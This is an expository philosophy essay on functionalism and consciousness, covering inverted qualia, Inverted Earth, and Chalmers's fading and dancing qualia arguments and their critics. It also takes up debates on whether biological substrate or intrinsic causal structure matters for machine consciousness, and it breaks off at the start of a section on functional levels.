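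If one man inherited both defects, his R-cones would contain the G pigment and his G-cones the R pigment. Suppose a tomato produces activity of 8 in Maria's R-cones and 3 in her G-cones, so her channel carries +5. In this man the figures are reversed and the channel carries −5, so the model predicts that the tomato looks green to him. The sum r + g is unchanged, so blues and yellows look normal. He would have learned to call tomatoes "red" like everyone else. Vision scientists call this pseudonormal vision, and Nida-Rümelin cites a 1974 estimate by Thomas Piantanida that it occurs in about 14 of every 10,000 males.

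Nida-Rümelin's argument doesn't require such men to exist. Whether they would be functional duplicates of other people depends on whether red and green have different innate effects, for example on emotion, that learning can't override. Only experiments could settle this, but analytic functionalists have to say we can know without any experiments that a functional duplicate with swapped colour experiences is a contradiction. Nida-Rümelin thinks a philosophical theory should not, without strong reasons, rule out as incoherent something that scientists take seriously.

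Nobody has found a person with swapped pigments, judging by Peter Ross's *Color Science and Spectrum Inversion* (1999) and his other replies to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* now describes actual cases of red-green inversion from this cause as unlikely. The prediction also assumes that these men's cones connect to the brain in the same way as everyone else's.

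A functionalist can also accept everything in the model except its description of the experience. Perhaps +5 in Maria and −5 in the pseudonormal man are two realizers of the same experience, since both make people say "red". Nida-Rümelin answers that vision scientists describe the man's colours as swapped. I don't find this convincing on its own, because a functionalist can reply that the scientists' experiments don't test their assumption that a given channel value produces the same experience in everyone.

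Her point about someone whose cone pigments changed places in adulthood is stronger. On the standard model, he would notice the change and report that tomatoes had turned green. Anyone who denied that his colour experience had changed, because cones should be classed as R or G by the light they respond to, would have to reject his report.

### One person before and after

Gilbert Harman gave the functionalist's reply a more general form. Suppose that a certain pattern of activity in Maria's visual cortex occurs when she sees tomatoes, and that in another person it occurs when he sees grass. It is tempting to conclude that grass looks to him the way tomatoes look to her. But their brains as a whole are not in the same state, because the activity leads her to say "red" and to group what she sees with blood, and leads him to say "green" and to group it with limes. Harman thinks we should compare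 these larger states. Block admits that the defender of swapped colours has no good answer at this stage, so he turns to changes within one person:

1. Maria has normal colour vision.
2. Surgeons fit devices behind her eyes that invert colours. Tomatoes now look the way grass used to look, and she says so.
3. She gets used to calling tomatoes "red" again, but remembers that they once looked different.
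4. She forgets everything about the time before the operation.

At the end, Maria functions as she did at the start, at least in the ways that matter to colour, but tomatoes seem to look to her the way grass once did. Her reports after the operation are evidence that her colours were swapped.

Block considers the third stage the most vulnerable, because Maria's experiences might gradually return to normal while she relearns her colour words. Dennett doubts that her memory could rule this out. If tomatoes struck you as red without any effort, but you seemed to remember them looking different, you might reasonably suspect your memory. Chalmers uses switches within one person, which he calls dancing qualia, to argue for the opposite conclusion, that functional duplicates have the same experiences.

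### Inverted Earth

Block also has an example in which nobody has to adapt. On Inverted Earth, which he credits to Harman, everything has the complementary colour of its counterpart on Earth, so the sky is yellow and the grass is red. The inhabitants use "blue" to mean yellow and "red" to mean green. Kidnappers drug Maria, fit her with colour-inverting lenses and leave her there. The lenses cancel the inversion, so she notices nothing unusual when she wakes up.

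That morning she looks at the yellow sky and wrongly thinks it is blue. Block argues that after fifty years there, she means yellow by "blue", as her neighbours do, and her thoughts about the sky have become correct. Yet the sky looks to her just as it did at home. The experience that blue things used to cause, and that guided her dealings with them, is now caused by yellow things and guides her dealings with those instead. Her experience has stayed the same while its role has changed, which is the reverse of the inverted spectrum.

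This is a problem only for functionalists who define roles partly by things in the world. If roles include only what happens within the body, Maria's haven't changed. Block then asks what internal role could distinguish experiences of red from experiences of green. Beliefs such as "blood is red" can't be what distinguishes them, because someone could grow up in a room where a computer changed the colour of everything every ten seconds. That person would see colours without having any such beliefs. A functionalist can reply that they would still find orange more like red than like green. If human colour space is as asymmetrical as the matching experiments suggest, such relations may be enough to distinguish the experiences.

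Block's main target is representationalism, the view that what an experience is like depends entirely on how it represents the world. Harman and Michael Tye defend it. Harman argues that when Maria attends to her experience of the sky, she finds only features of the sky, such as its blueness. But if her experience on Inverted Earth has come to represent yellow and still feels the same as her old experience of blue, what it is like can't depend only on what it represents.

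One reply is to deny that Maria's experience ever comes to represent yellow. Her eyes and brain developed on Earth, so perhaps the sky still looks blue to her and she remains mistaken about its colour. Tye accepts a similar conclusion about the ordinary inverted spectrum, that an inverted person is wrong about how things look to them. The drawback of this reply is that Maria's colour vision deceives her for fifty years even though it works perfectly well for her.

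A representationalist could say instead that Maria's experience changes along with what it represents, and that she doesn't notice because her memories change too. Two people with identical brains could then have different experiences because they live in different places. That is hard to believe, though it is consistent with physicalism about whole worlds. Block relies on Maria noticing no difference when she wakes up, which is good evidence about the first morning but weak evidence about her experience fifty years later.

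### Inverted but not absent qualia

Shoemaker, who argued that no functional duplicate of a conscious being could lack experience, accepts that a duplicate's experiences could differ from the original's. This is because he thinks we can functionally define similarity and difference between experiences, but not each particular quality. For example, similarity between two of Maria's experiences tends to make her believe that the things she is looking at are alike. Any functional duplicate of Maria must have states related in the same way, and Shoemaker thinks this guarantees that it has experiences. But the same pattern of similarities might hold among different qualities, and which qualities a creature has may depend on its physical realizers.

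On this view, the silicon copy of Maria certainly tastes something when it drinks coffee, but it may not taste what she does. Shoemaker therefore gives up the claim that the taste of coffee is a functional state, which Lewis would have considered a defeat, but still holds that whether something has experiences at all is a matter of how it functions.

A critic could fairly ask why the material could make the difference between red and green but never between red and no experience at all. Shoemaker can answer that states without any feel can't resemble one another in how they feel, so they couldn't play the required role. Block could reply, as he did about pain, that some other relation between states might produce all the same beliefs about similarity. Shoemaker's compromise therefore depends on his argument against absent qualia, and someone who rejects that argument has no reason to allow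 inverted colours but rule out absent experience.

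## Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

Anyone who believes that Maria's silicon copy feels nothing when it drinks coffee, or that the coffee tastes different to it, should be able to say what would happen to Maria's experience if surgeons replaced her neurons with silicon parts, one at a time, until her brain was like the copy's. Chalmers argues that the only believable answer is that her experience would stay the same.

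### A principle about natural law

Chalmers's conclusion is the principle of organizational invariance. If a system is conscious, then any system with the same functional organisation, described finely enough, has experiences of exactly the same kind. To specify a functional organisation in his sense, we need three things:

1. a number of components;
2. the possible states of each component;
3. rules for how each component's next state depends on the inputs and on the present states of all the components, and for how the outputs depend on those states.

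If the components are in states s₁ to sₙ and the input is x, the rule for component i has the form

next sᵢ = fᵢ(s₁, …, sₙ, x).

A brain or a set of chips has the organisation if we can divide it into n parts whose states depend on one another in this way.

Chalmers wants to describe a system at a level fine enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. Treating a brain's two hemispheres as two components with a few states each would be much too coarse. He thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough, and that a coarser one might be. To be functional duplicates, two systems must also be in corresponding states at the time, since otherwise Maria's sleeping twin would count as her duplicate.

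The principle is about the actual laws of nature. Chalmers treats the strength of the laws connecting brains with experience as a separate question from which physical properties those laws involve. Physicalists and dualists disagree about the first question, and the principle answers only the second, so it is consistent with his belief that zombies are metaphysically possible. In his view, being able to make sense of a duplicate without experience no more refutes the principle than being able to make sense of a world without relativity refutes Einstein.

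Chalmers calls this view nonreductive functionalism because it doesn't require experiences to be functional states. It is compatible with some forms of physicalism, but he combines it with a dualism in which basic laws beyond those of physics link experience to the physical world.

The principle is also conditional. Mogensen (2025) notes in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that it could be true even if only living tissue could have the organisation of a brain.

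### Halfway to a robot

Chalmers first supposes that the principle is false. Then there could be a system with a chip in place of each of his neurons and no experience, which he calls Robot. He imagines himself at a basketball game, with fans shouting around him, players in bright red and yellow, and a throbbing headache. Robot is in the same situation and says the same things, but has none of these experiences.

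Chalmers then describes a series of systems between himself and Robot. In the first, a chip replaces one neuron. Tiny devices convert the electrical and chemical signals that reach the chip into digital form, the chip computes the neuron's response, and other devices convert the result back. In the second system, another chip replaces a neighbouring neuron, and the two chips can communicate digitally. As the patches of silicon grow, the brain's chemistry remains only outside them, until none is left. If other brain cells also affect the processing, chips replace them as well. Every system in the series has the same organisation as Chalmers, so it behaves as he does.

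Experience is present at one end of the series and absent at the other. Either it disappears all at once when a single chip goes in, or it fades.

If experience disappears all at once, surgeons could switch back and forth between one neuron and its chip, and a whole field of experience would blink on and off. Chalmers finds this bizarre. The replacement that ended experience would also come at an arbitrary point, perhaps with half the neurons left or a quarter. By working inside that neuron, the surgeons could narrow the cause down to a few molecules.

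If experience fades, a system about halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe, has some experience but much less than Chalmers. Joe might see tepid pink where Chalmers sees bright red, hear a distant rumble where Chalmers hears the roar of a crowd, and feel a slight twinge where Chalmers feels a headache. But Joe has the same organisation as Chalmers, so he still praises the vivid uniforms and complains about the noise. If judgements are functional states, he also judges that his experiences are vivid. He is conscious and rational, but he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing and has no way to find out.

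Chalmers thinks it very unlikely that such a being could exist. Experience fades when someone falls asleep, but the person's functioning fades with it, and a drowsy person doesn't usually claim to be wide awake. In the cases we know, conscious beings who are rational and paying attention can judge their own experiences fairly accurately. Chalmers concludes that experience would neither vanish nor fade during the replacement, so Robot is conscious.

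Chalmers extends the argument to the nation of China by imagining people with radios replacing the neurons one at a time. The people could then take over one another's tasks, keeping written records of each component's state, until one person did all the work. He thinks the whole system would still have the experience if the records preserved the causal organisation, though the person doing the work would not share it.

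### Whether experience could vanish at once

Chalmers rejects sudden loss of experience mainly because it would need a basic law with a jump in it, and he says we know of no other such law. Aides, in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, offers two counterexamples. If someone cuts a rope one fibre at a time, a single cut eventually makes the vase hanging from it fall and smash. The frequency of light varies continuously, but only light above a certain frequency can knock an electron out of a metal, and the electron either leaves or stays.

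The rope doesn't worry Chalmers much. He accepts that a small change can have a large effect, but says the effect then passes through intermediate values, as the vase passes through every height on its way to the floor. The electron is a better counterexample. Aides also asks why we should expect to learn anything from physics about how experience disappears if, as Chalmers believes, we could never have predicted experience from physics. Chalmers can reply only that we should expect the laws about experience to resemble the other laws we know, which is a fairly weak reason.

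Mogensen discusses a more exact proposal, made by Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez in 2024. Let H be how vivid an experience is and let L be a quantity that falls as neurons are lost. Suppose that vividness changes over time at the rate

LH + H³ − H⁵.

Vividness is steady when this rate is zero, which happens when H = 0 or when H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L))/2. At L = 0, vividness can stay at 1, and this steady level falls only to about 0.71 as L falls to −0.25. Below −0.25, the square root is not a real number, so the only steady level is zero. Losing one more neuron could therefore end a fairly vivid experience.

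The equation makes sudden loss look less bizarre, but it doesn't make it likely. Mogensen objects that nobody has given a reason to think vividness obeys this equation. Even if it does, vividness still falls through every value between 0.71 and zero, and the equation doesn't settle whether the fall is quick by ordinary standards. But if it were quick, a system like Joe would exist only for a moment, and Chalmers needs him to last long enough for his mistakes to seem incredible.

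### Whether anyone could be as wrong as Joe

In a passage that Chalmers quotes, John Searle suggests that the patient would know what was happening. As the silicon spreads, the patient's experience shrinks. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees. He wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." On this account, the patient partway through the replacement has true beliefs about his experience, but they no longer control what he says.

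Chalmers replies that there is nowhere in the brain for these beliefs to be. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when the patient was enjoying the game, and Searle presumably doesn't think the chips have the horrified thoughts. Searle would have to say that silicon in one part of the brain changes what the same activity in another part means, and that the new meaning happens to be an accurate complaint. Searle also suggests that the patient might become paralysed, but a paralysed patient would no longer be a functional duplicate.

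If Joe doesn't know what is happening to him, he is badly mistaken, and some real people seem to make similar mistakes. Some patients with Anton syndrome, who are blind from brain damage, insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that the systems that form these patients' beliefs are impaired, as their confabulations show, while Joe is sensible and thoughtful. Chalmers claims only that a rational being whose mind is working properly couldn't be so wrong.

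Block disputes that Joe's mind is working properly. According to Mogensen, Block argues in a 2023 book that the processes Joe uses to introspect are misfiring, which it is natural to call a malfunction. Chalmers counts these processes as healthy because they have the same organisation as a healthy person's. But people who think a brain's material matters to experience have no reason to accept that standard of health.

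Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, asks why the people Chalmers wants to convince should trust what Joe says. They are unsure whether Robot is conscious even though it insists that it is, so they already doubt such reports from silicon. Joe is somewhere between Robot and Chalmers, whose reports they trust. We could extend our trust in Chalmers forward along the series to Joe, or our distrust of Robot back to him, and the example gives us no reason to prefer either.

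Schwitzgebel also explains how Joe could be wrong about his own experience. In a deliberately crude model, one part of the brain introspects by using signals from the other parts to detect what they are experiencing. Even if a silicon visual area produces no experience of red, it sends the same signal a biological one would have sent, so the introspecting part reports an experience of red. Similarly, someone with excellent eyesight will call a red tree green if a device between them and the tree turns red light into green.

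This removes much of the support for Chalmers's premise. He relies on what we have observed about conscious beings, but all the beings we have observed have brains made of neurons throughout. Block grants that we know of no conscious being as unreliable about its own experience as Joe would be, but we also know of none with a brain like Joe's. It would be neater if experience and reports always matched, but Schwitzgebel, who accepts Chalmers's conclusion for other reasons, notes that the argument's intended audience suspects they may not.

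### Chips and recordings

When Chalmers imagines replacing a neuron with a chip, he assumes only that the chip gives the same responses to the same signals. He leaves open whether the chip contributes to experience, so he does not beg the question.

A critic can object that no chip could give the same responses as a neuron. Neurons might do something that no computer can compute, or, as Cao argued in a 2022 article cited in Mogensen's 2024 working paper, it might be very hard to get individual neurons and silicon parts to interact as neurons do. Chalmers replies that the principle is only about functional duplicates, and if silicon can't do what neurons do, there are no silicon functional duplicates. He doesn't see how a merely technical obstacle, such as a lack of space for the chip, bears on the principle. But the less silicon can do, the less we can conclude about silicon copies from the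 principle.

Another worry is that Chalmers's reasoning proves too much. In *The partial brain thought experiment*, Mallah describes an argument by Bishop about a series of replacement parts that have the right physical activity without the right causal relations. Each part might, for example, play back a recording of what its neuron would have done during the game. The system would still say all the same things that afternoon. If experience can neither vanish nor fade in Chalmers's series, it seems that it can't in this one either, and the result is a conscious collection of recordings whose parts don't respond to one another.

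This wouldn't contradict organizational invariance, since the principle allows systems with a different organisation to be conscious. But it would suggest that organisation isn't what makes them conscious. Chalmers could answer that a brain made half of recordings isn't rational in the way Joe is. If someone turned off the lights, the recordings would carry on as though the uniforms were still visible. We would expect a system that impaired to make mistakes about its own experience, so its experience could fade without creating the problem Joe creates.

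### Systems that are neither conscious nor unconscious

Some critics think Chalmers makes the same mistake as someone who argues that a single grain of sand is a heap, because a million grains are a heap and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Chalmers points out that he never assumes that one replacement makes no difference. He allows that experience could fade gradually, then argues on separate grounds that the halfway cases are implausible.

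Mogensen agrees that the argument differs in form from the heap argument, but thinks vagueness still provides a reply to it. Suppose experiencing the basketball game is a certain pattern of activity spread across a brain. During the replacement the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that the pattern is in a brain. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the metal with gold. Halfway through, there is no definite answer to whether a bronze of Aristotle is on the pedestal, but there is definitely no bronze of anyone else. Similarly, there may be no definite answer to whether Joe has Chalmers's vivid experience, but he definitely has no other experience, such as a faded one. Joe is then not a conscious being who is wrong about his experience, because he isn't definitely conscious.

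To see how this is supposed to avoid a sudden loss, suppose a system needs some minimum share of a brain's neurons to be conscious, and we could reasonably set that minimum anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent. On one theory of vagueness, a statement is true if it is true wherever we draw the line within that range. A system with 70 per cent of the neurons is then conscious, and one with 30 per cent is not. For a system with 50 per cent, it is neither true that it is conscious nor true that it is not. No single replacement definitely ended experience, because we could have drawn the line somewhere else.

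But this theory still implies that experience ends at some replacement or other, since every way of drawing the line puts the end somewhere. Other philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries we can't discover, which also implies a sudden loss. Mogensen tries to make such a loss easier to accept with another comparison. Someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over, pressing less hard each time. The writing gets fainter until no sentence is left, but the socks it describes never get paler. Perhaps Joe's experience likewise keeps representing the uniforms as bright until it stops altogether. We learn about our experiences mostly by attending to what they represent, so Joe would have little to notice. The comparison shows that a sudden loss needn't be mysterious, but it gives no independent reason to think that experience disappears as handwriting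 does.

Chalmers could reject this argument by denying that there are borderline cases of consciousness. Many philosophers share his intuition that there either is or isn't something it is like to be a creature. Mogensen answers that our ancestors evolved gradually from single cells, so a sharp line between conscious and unconscious life would be surprising. The boundary of what counts as brain activity is also obviously vague, so anyone who identifies experience with brain activity has a reason to expect borderline cases of experience.

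Mogensen needs a further assumption, because the surgeons could replace all the neurons that handle vision before touching any others. We might then expect Joe to hear the crowd clearly and see nothing while insisting that he could see the game, so he would be definitely conscious and definitely wrong. To avoid this, Mogensen proposes that any part of the brain's activity is conscious only as part of an overall pattern that counts as brain activity. With a silicon visual area, either the whole original experience is still there, or none of it is, or there is no definite answer. Oddly, this means that chips in the visual area could make it indefinite whether Joe hears anything, even though nobody has touched the neurons he uses for hearing.

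Chalmers isn't well placed to object, because he has defended a similar holism about experience, with some caveats. Mogensen also argues that some of the best reasons for rejecting holism would weaken Chalmers's argument in a different way. According to Victor Lamme's theory, for example, local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. If so, healthy people may have experiences they can't introspect, and Joe's errors would be less surprising. Mogensen accepts that a third position might avoid both problems, but Chalmers would have to defend it.

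### An apple that changes colour

The argument about Joe doesn't rule out swapped colours. If Robot sees blue where Chalmers sees red, the systems between them can have intermediate experiences. Their colour experiences will still be as varied and as intense as they claim. Chalmers therefore gives a second argument, about what he calls dancing qualia.

He considers ten steps from his own brain to Robot's, each of which replaces a tenth of the neurons. Let D be the difference between the experiences of red and blue, and let the differences at the ten steps be d₁ to d₁₀. A route through intermediate colours can't be shorter than the direct one, so

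D ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀.

At least one step must therefore involve a difference of D/10 or more. Red and blue are so unlike that ten unnoticeable changes could not turn one into the other. So there are two neighbouring systems whose experiences differ enough that someone who had both would notice, even though at most a tenth of the brain differs between them. For simplicity, Chalmers supposes that he is one of these systems and sees red, and that the other, Bill, sees blue.

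Surgeons now build a copy of Bill's silicon circuit and install it in Chalmers's head as a backup, next to the neurons that do the same job. Both circuits receive the same signals, so their states stay matched, but a switch determines which one affects the rest of the brain. Chalmers looks at an apple and sees red. When someone switches him to the silicon circuit, he becomes like Bill in every relevant way, so he sees blue. Flipping the switch back and forth makes his experience of the apple alternate between red and blue.

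But his organisation is the same as if nobody had touched the switch, so he doesn't react or even lose his train of thought. The apple in front of him seems to change from red to blue and back, and he doesn't notice. Chalmers thinks this is even harder to believe than Joe's case. If it could happen, he adds, it might be happening to us now, since the molecules in our brains are always changing in ways that don't affect their function.

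Chalmers limits the replacement to about a tenth of the brain because swapping half might create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change. This leaves room for very slight inversions, such as from dark red to a slightly darker red, since ten unnoticeable steps could add up to one. Experiences at the edge of attention might also change unnoticed. He regards these exceptions as possible but arbitrary.

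In 1995 he also thought this argument worked against absent qualia and was the stronger of the two. According to Mogensen, he now prefers the argument about Joe.

Even if both arguments succeed, they don't show that functional duplicates must share our experiences in every possible world. A proof that unnoticed fading and switching are contradictory would show that if one system with a given organisation has an experience, all systems with that organisation have it. But we know only from observation that some system with Maria's organisation has experiences. In a zombie world, no such system has experiences, so no experience fades when chips replace neurons.

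### Whether there is a change to notice

In *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) accept that it would be incredible for one person to see the colours dance without reporting it. But they think Chalmers confuses a change of experience with an experience of change. They call the body CarboBob with the original visual cortex and SiliBob with the silicon one. CarboBob sees the apple as red and SiliBob sees it as blue, but it doesn't follow that either experiences a change from red to blue.

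Noticing a change seems to involve remembering how things were before. Van Heuveln and colleagues suggest that we remember a colour by reactivating some of the mechanisms we used to see it, including those in the visual cortex. SiliBob would therefore use the silicon cortex to remember the apple, and would remember it as having always been blue, while CarboBob would remember it as having always been red.

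They also imagine replacing the whole brain instantly with a silicon copy. The copy would be in the same physical state even if no biological brain had preceded it, so it could hardly experience a difference between its own colours and its predecessor's. They think the same applies when only the cortex is switched. SiliBob's physical state after the switch is the same as if the silicon cortex had always been connected, in which case there would have been no change to notice.

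Chalmers can reply that replacing a whole brain may replace the person, which is why he changes only a small part. The point about memory is harder to answer, because it applies even if there is only one person. It explains why the person would fail to notice the change, but they would still have had two very different experiences of the apple, one after the other, while looking straight at it. That is absurd, rather than merely strange, only if people must be able to notice changes in their own experience. Those who think experience depends on the brain's material have no obvious reason to accept this.

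Aides argues that the switch might be noticeable. If neurons behave partly at random, the biological and silicon circuits will drift into slightly different states, and switching between them could produce a flicker that neither would produce alone. But switching between two biological circuits could produce the same flicker, so noticing it would not be evidence that silicon changes the colours.

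### If judgements are not functional states

Much of the case against Joe assumes that he judges his experiences to be vivid, which follows if judgements are functional states. But someone might hold that a real judgement requires consciousness, or that conscious thought isn't physical. Joe's remark about the bright uniforms might then express no judgement, in which case he isn't wrong about anything. Schwitzgebel points out that even a proof that introspection is infallible wouldn't help Chalmers here, because an opponent could say Joe isn't really introspecting.

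Chalmers answers that, whatever judgements are, replacing neurons with chips without changing the organisation is very unlikely to add new ones, such as "My qualia just flipped." This works against Searle, whose patient suddenly has horrified thoughts, but less well if thoughts are only lost. Joe's thoughts might fade along with his experiences, so that he kept talking fluently while thinking less and less. An opponent who already believes that Robot talks without thinking shouldn't find this much harder to accept.

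The dancing argument holds up better. Both circuits support vivid experience, so the person looking at the apple can think clearly before and after the switch. If he thinks the apple's colour has changed, he has a new thought without any new process in his brain. If he doesn't, he has missed a striking change while paying full attention. An opponent can't avoid this choice just by denying that judgements are functional states, but can avoid it by saying, as van Heuveln and colleagues suggest, that the person's memory of the apple changes along with the colour he sees.

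Someone who thinks that non-physical thoughts move the body can accept organizational invariance without learning much from it. If Maria's thoughts help move her hand towards the sugar, a copy without those thoughts would need something else to help move its hand. Otherwise it wouldn't behave as she does, so it wouldn't be her functional duplicate.

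## Whether the material of a brain matters

Some physicalists think a silicon copy of Maria could share her functional organisation and still taste nothing, because her experience depends on the biology of her brain. Others doubt that silicon could share her organisation. Only the first view conflicts with Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance, since the principle applies to functional duplicates but leaves open which materials could make one.

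### Extrapolating from ourselves

In the 1970s, Block suspected that qualia depend on the physiology or chemistry of the brain. In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026), Block turns this suspicion into an argument against taking computational functionalism for granted. Computational functionalists hold that performing certain computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. A computation is a role that very different mechanisms can realize. Block asks whether the computations that go with consciousness need a particular kind of mechanism.

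We can't tell from our own case whether the material of a brain matters, because in us the computations and the biological mechanisms always occur together. To decide whether some other kind of being is conscious, we have to extrapolate from ourselves, either from what our brains compute or from the mechanisms that do the computing. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Block said we have no reason to favour either starting point. If he had to assign probabilities, he would give each 50 per cent.

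The starting point matters most for beings that resemble us in only one of these respects. Maria's silicon copy shares her computations but not her mechanisms. An insect has neurons much like ours but performs simpler computations. According to the blog post *Does consciousness require biology?*, Block suggests that theories based on computation will tend to favour AI systems over insects as candidates for consciousness, and that theories based on mechanisms may favour insects.

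Block is right that the human case leaves both hypotheses open, but that doesn't make them equally likely. All the people we know to be conscious also have blood and were born on Earth, and nobody gives even odds to the hypothesis that consciousness requires either. To justify his 50 per cent, Block needs a mechanism plausibly connected with experience.

### What the mechanism might be

Block doesn't think the material matters in itself, but he thinks the way the mechanism works might. Neurons work by moving ions such as calcium and potassium, and he allows that other ions might do as well, or perhaps even some kind of silicon. For example, an abacus and an electronic calculator add by different processes, and this sort of difference might matter to consciousness, but it wouldn't matter whether the abacus was made of wood or iron. So Block could accept that a copy of Maria made from unfamiliar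 chemicals tastes its coffee, as long as signals pass through it in much the same way as through her.

Block's main candidate is electrochemical signalling. A signal travels along a neuron electrically, usually crosses to the next neuron as a chemical, and then becomes electrical again. Comb jellies, which may have been the first animals, have an almost entirely electrical nervous system during at least one stage of life. Block told Carroll that they were a kind of evolutionary dead end, while animals with electrochemical nervous systems gave rise to much more complex animals, including us. He says it is speculation that electrochemical signalling led to consciousness, and he notes that biologists are still revising their view of which animals came first.

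The comb jellies are weak evidence about experience. They have survived, so their nervous systems work well enough for them, and a lineage can become more complex without becoming more conscious. Block also considers whether chemical signals might have made learning possible or let neurons inhibit one another, though he admits that some electrical connections inhibit too. But learning and inhibition are functions, so if chemistry mattered because it allowed animals to learn, a chip that learned in the same way should do just as well.

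*Does consciousness require biology?* generalizes this objection. Any mechanism Block picks will have causes and effects, so it will fill a role at a lower level. For example, a chemical released by one neuron has the role of making the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The disagreement would then be about how finely we need to describe the functions, not about whether functions are enough. Block answers that if we keep descending, we eventually reach something that isn't a computation, unless the universe is made of information. This is a good reply to someone who thinks every role is a computation, but functionalists don't have to think that. The spread of a chemical between cells is a causal process with a role in the brain, whether or not it computes anything.

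A better answer for Block is that a mechanism can fill a role without being identical to it, as the fluid does in his hydraulic computer. The chemistry of Maria's brain might help determine which neurons fire, and her experience might consist in the chemistry itself. A chip could then have the same effect on the other neurons without contributing any experience.

This shows that the biological hypothesis is coherent, but it also makes the required mechanism harder to find. If a chip could have all the same effects as a chemical, those effects don't explain why the chemical should produce experience and the chip shouldn't. Block accepts that if biology is crucial, we will need a breakthrough to understand why.

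### Simulated rain and simulated brains

A computer that simulates a rainstorm doesn't get wet. Many people conclude that a computer simulating Maria's brain wouldn't taste coffee. Block prefers to make the point without the word "simulation". A machine could carry out computations that match every step of water freezing into a crystalline solid without anything freezing. But a machine that carried out the computations involved in reasoning would arguably be reasoning. Block thinks we don't know whether consciousness is more like freezing or reasoning.

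Carroll objected that a simulated person in the simulated storm would say they were getting wet. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth replies that this kind of objection assumes the simulated person has experiences, and so assumes that computation is enough for experience. But the comparison with rain assumes the opposite. We know that a computer simulating a storm doesn't get wet because we know what wetness is. We would need to know as much about experience before we could say that a simulation must lack it.

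Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, argue that the comparison also runs together several relations that a machine might have to a brain. They distinguish four:

| Relation to Maria's brain | What it requires |
|---|---|
| External simulation | Someone interprets the machine's states as standing for states of her brain. |
| Implementation | The machine's physical states change as the computation requires, for every relevant input and not just during one run. |
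| Intrinsic realization | The machine implements the computation, and the states involved are real divisions in the machine that affect how it behaves when something disturbs it. |
| Duplication | The machine has the relevant organisation and also the relevant physical constitution. |

Ian Hinckfuss's labelled bucket of water doesn't implement anything, because the labels fit only what actually happened. Requiring intrinsic realization also excludes a subtler case, in which an observer finds a code that makes a machine's states follow the right pattern for all inputs, but the code's groupings make no difference to the machine itself. Kanai and Ma think that a system has to realize the right organisation intrinsically to be conscious, and that it can do this even if we call it a simulation.

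They conclude that if experience depends only on a system's intrinsic causal and computational organisation, then any system with the same organisation as Maria has the same experience. They don't claim to have refuted the view that experience depends on a biological substrate, but they do conclude that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulation has to identify some relevant structure it lacks. Block could fairly object that this asks too much of him, because on the biological hypothesis the simulation might have all the relevant structure but not the mechanism that experience requires.

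The comparison with rain is also less persuasive for the copy with a chip for every neuron. Its chips send signals to real muscles, so Maria's hand actually reaches for the sugar rather than merely being represented as reaching for it. The copy lacks some of her chemistry, but we can't show that it lacks her experience by pointing out that simulated things aren't real.

### Two devices with the same behaviour

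In earlier work, Kanai and Ma counted two states of a system as the same functional state if no sequence of inputs, however long, would lead to different outputs. They now think this leaves out too much, because it makes a lookup table equivalent to a brain with the same behaviour. A better description would also include what happens when someone intervenes on the system's internal parts.

Suppose two devices each contain two units that are either on (1) or off (0). At every step, each device receives a 0 or a 1 as input and outputs the state of its second unit.

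- In the "line", unit A copies the input, and unit B copies what A was one step earlier.
- In the "loop", unit P comes on if an odd number of P, Q and the input are 1. Unit Q comes on if exactly one of P and Q was on one step earlier.

If both start with everything off and receive 1, 0, 1, 1, they go through these states:

| Input | A, B in the line | P, Q in the loop | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
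| Start | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |

Both devices repeat each input one step late, so their outputs always match. Q is on exactly when B is on, and P is on exactly when A and B differ, so each state of one device corresponds to exactly one state of the other. But their causal structures differ. In the line, A affects B but B affects neither unit, while in the loop P and Q affect each other.

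This difference matters in integrated information theory, which holds that an experience is identical to the structure of causes and effects within a physical system. Its supporters start from what they take to be the essential properties of experience and work out what a physical system would need in order to have them. One requirement is that the system's causal powers can't be reduced to those of its separate parts. Seth explains that, on this theory, a network in which signals only move forward has no consciousness, while one with the right kind of feedback has some, whatever either is made of. The line would therefore have no experience. The loop has the kind of feedback the theory requires, but how much integrated information it has, if any, also depends on its current state.

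Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, explains that researchers usually study the theory with networks of three to six such units. The number of states and possible divisions grows exponentially with network size, so nobody can do the full calculation for a brain. But the theory offers an explanation for why the cerebellum doesn't seem to contribute to experience, even though it has more neurons than the cortex. The explanation is that its connections are arranged in separate modules and run mostly forward.

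Whether the line and the loop are functional duplicates in Chalmers's sense depends on what we count as a component. If each unit is a component, they aren't duplicates, because A's next state depends only on the input, while the next states of P and Q each depend on both units. If each whole device is a single component with four possible states, they have the same organisation. Chalmers asked for a description fine enough to determine everything a system is disposed to do, and the one-component description does this. His standard for brains is stricter because he chooses neurons as the components, but his requirement about behaviour doesn't force that choice.

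Kanai and Ma cite a 2024 paper in which Findlay and colleagues argue that, according to integrated information theory, an ordinary computer could simulate another system of logic gates perfectly without being equivalent to it in experience. On that theory, a computer simulating Maria's brain would lack her experience because its circuits have the wrong causal structure. A machine with suitable physical connections might have her experience, even if it had no living parts. Critics doubt that any experiment could support a theory that separates experience from behaviour in this way, an objection known as the unfolding argument.

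### Which functions matter

These disputes are partly about how deep into a system its relevant organisation goes. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, arrange functional descriptions in five levels and ask which level each theory of consciousness takes to be critical. We can apply the levels to copies of Maria:

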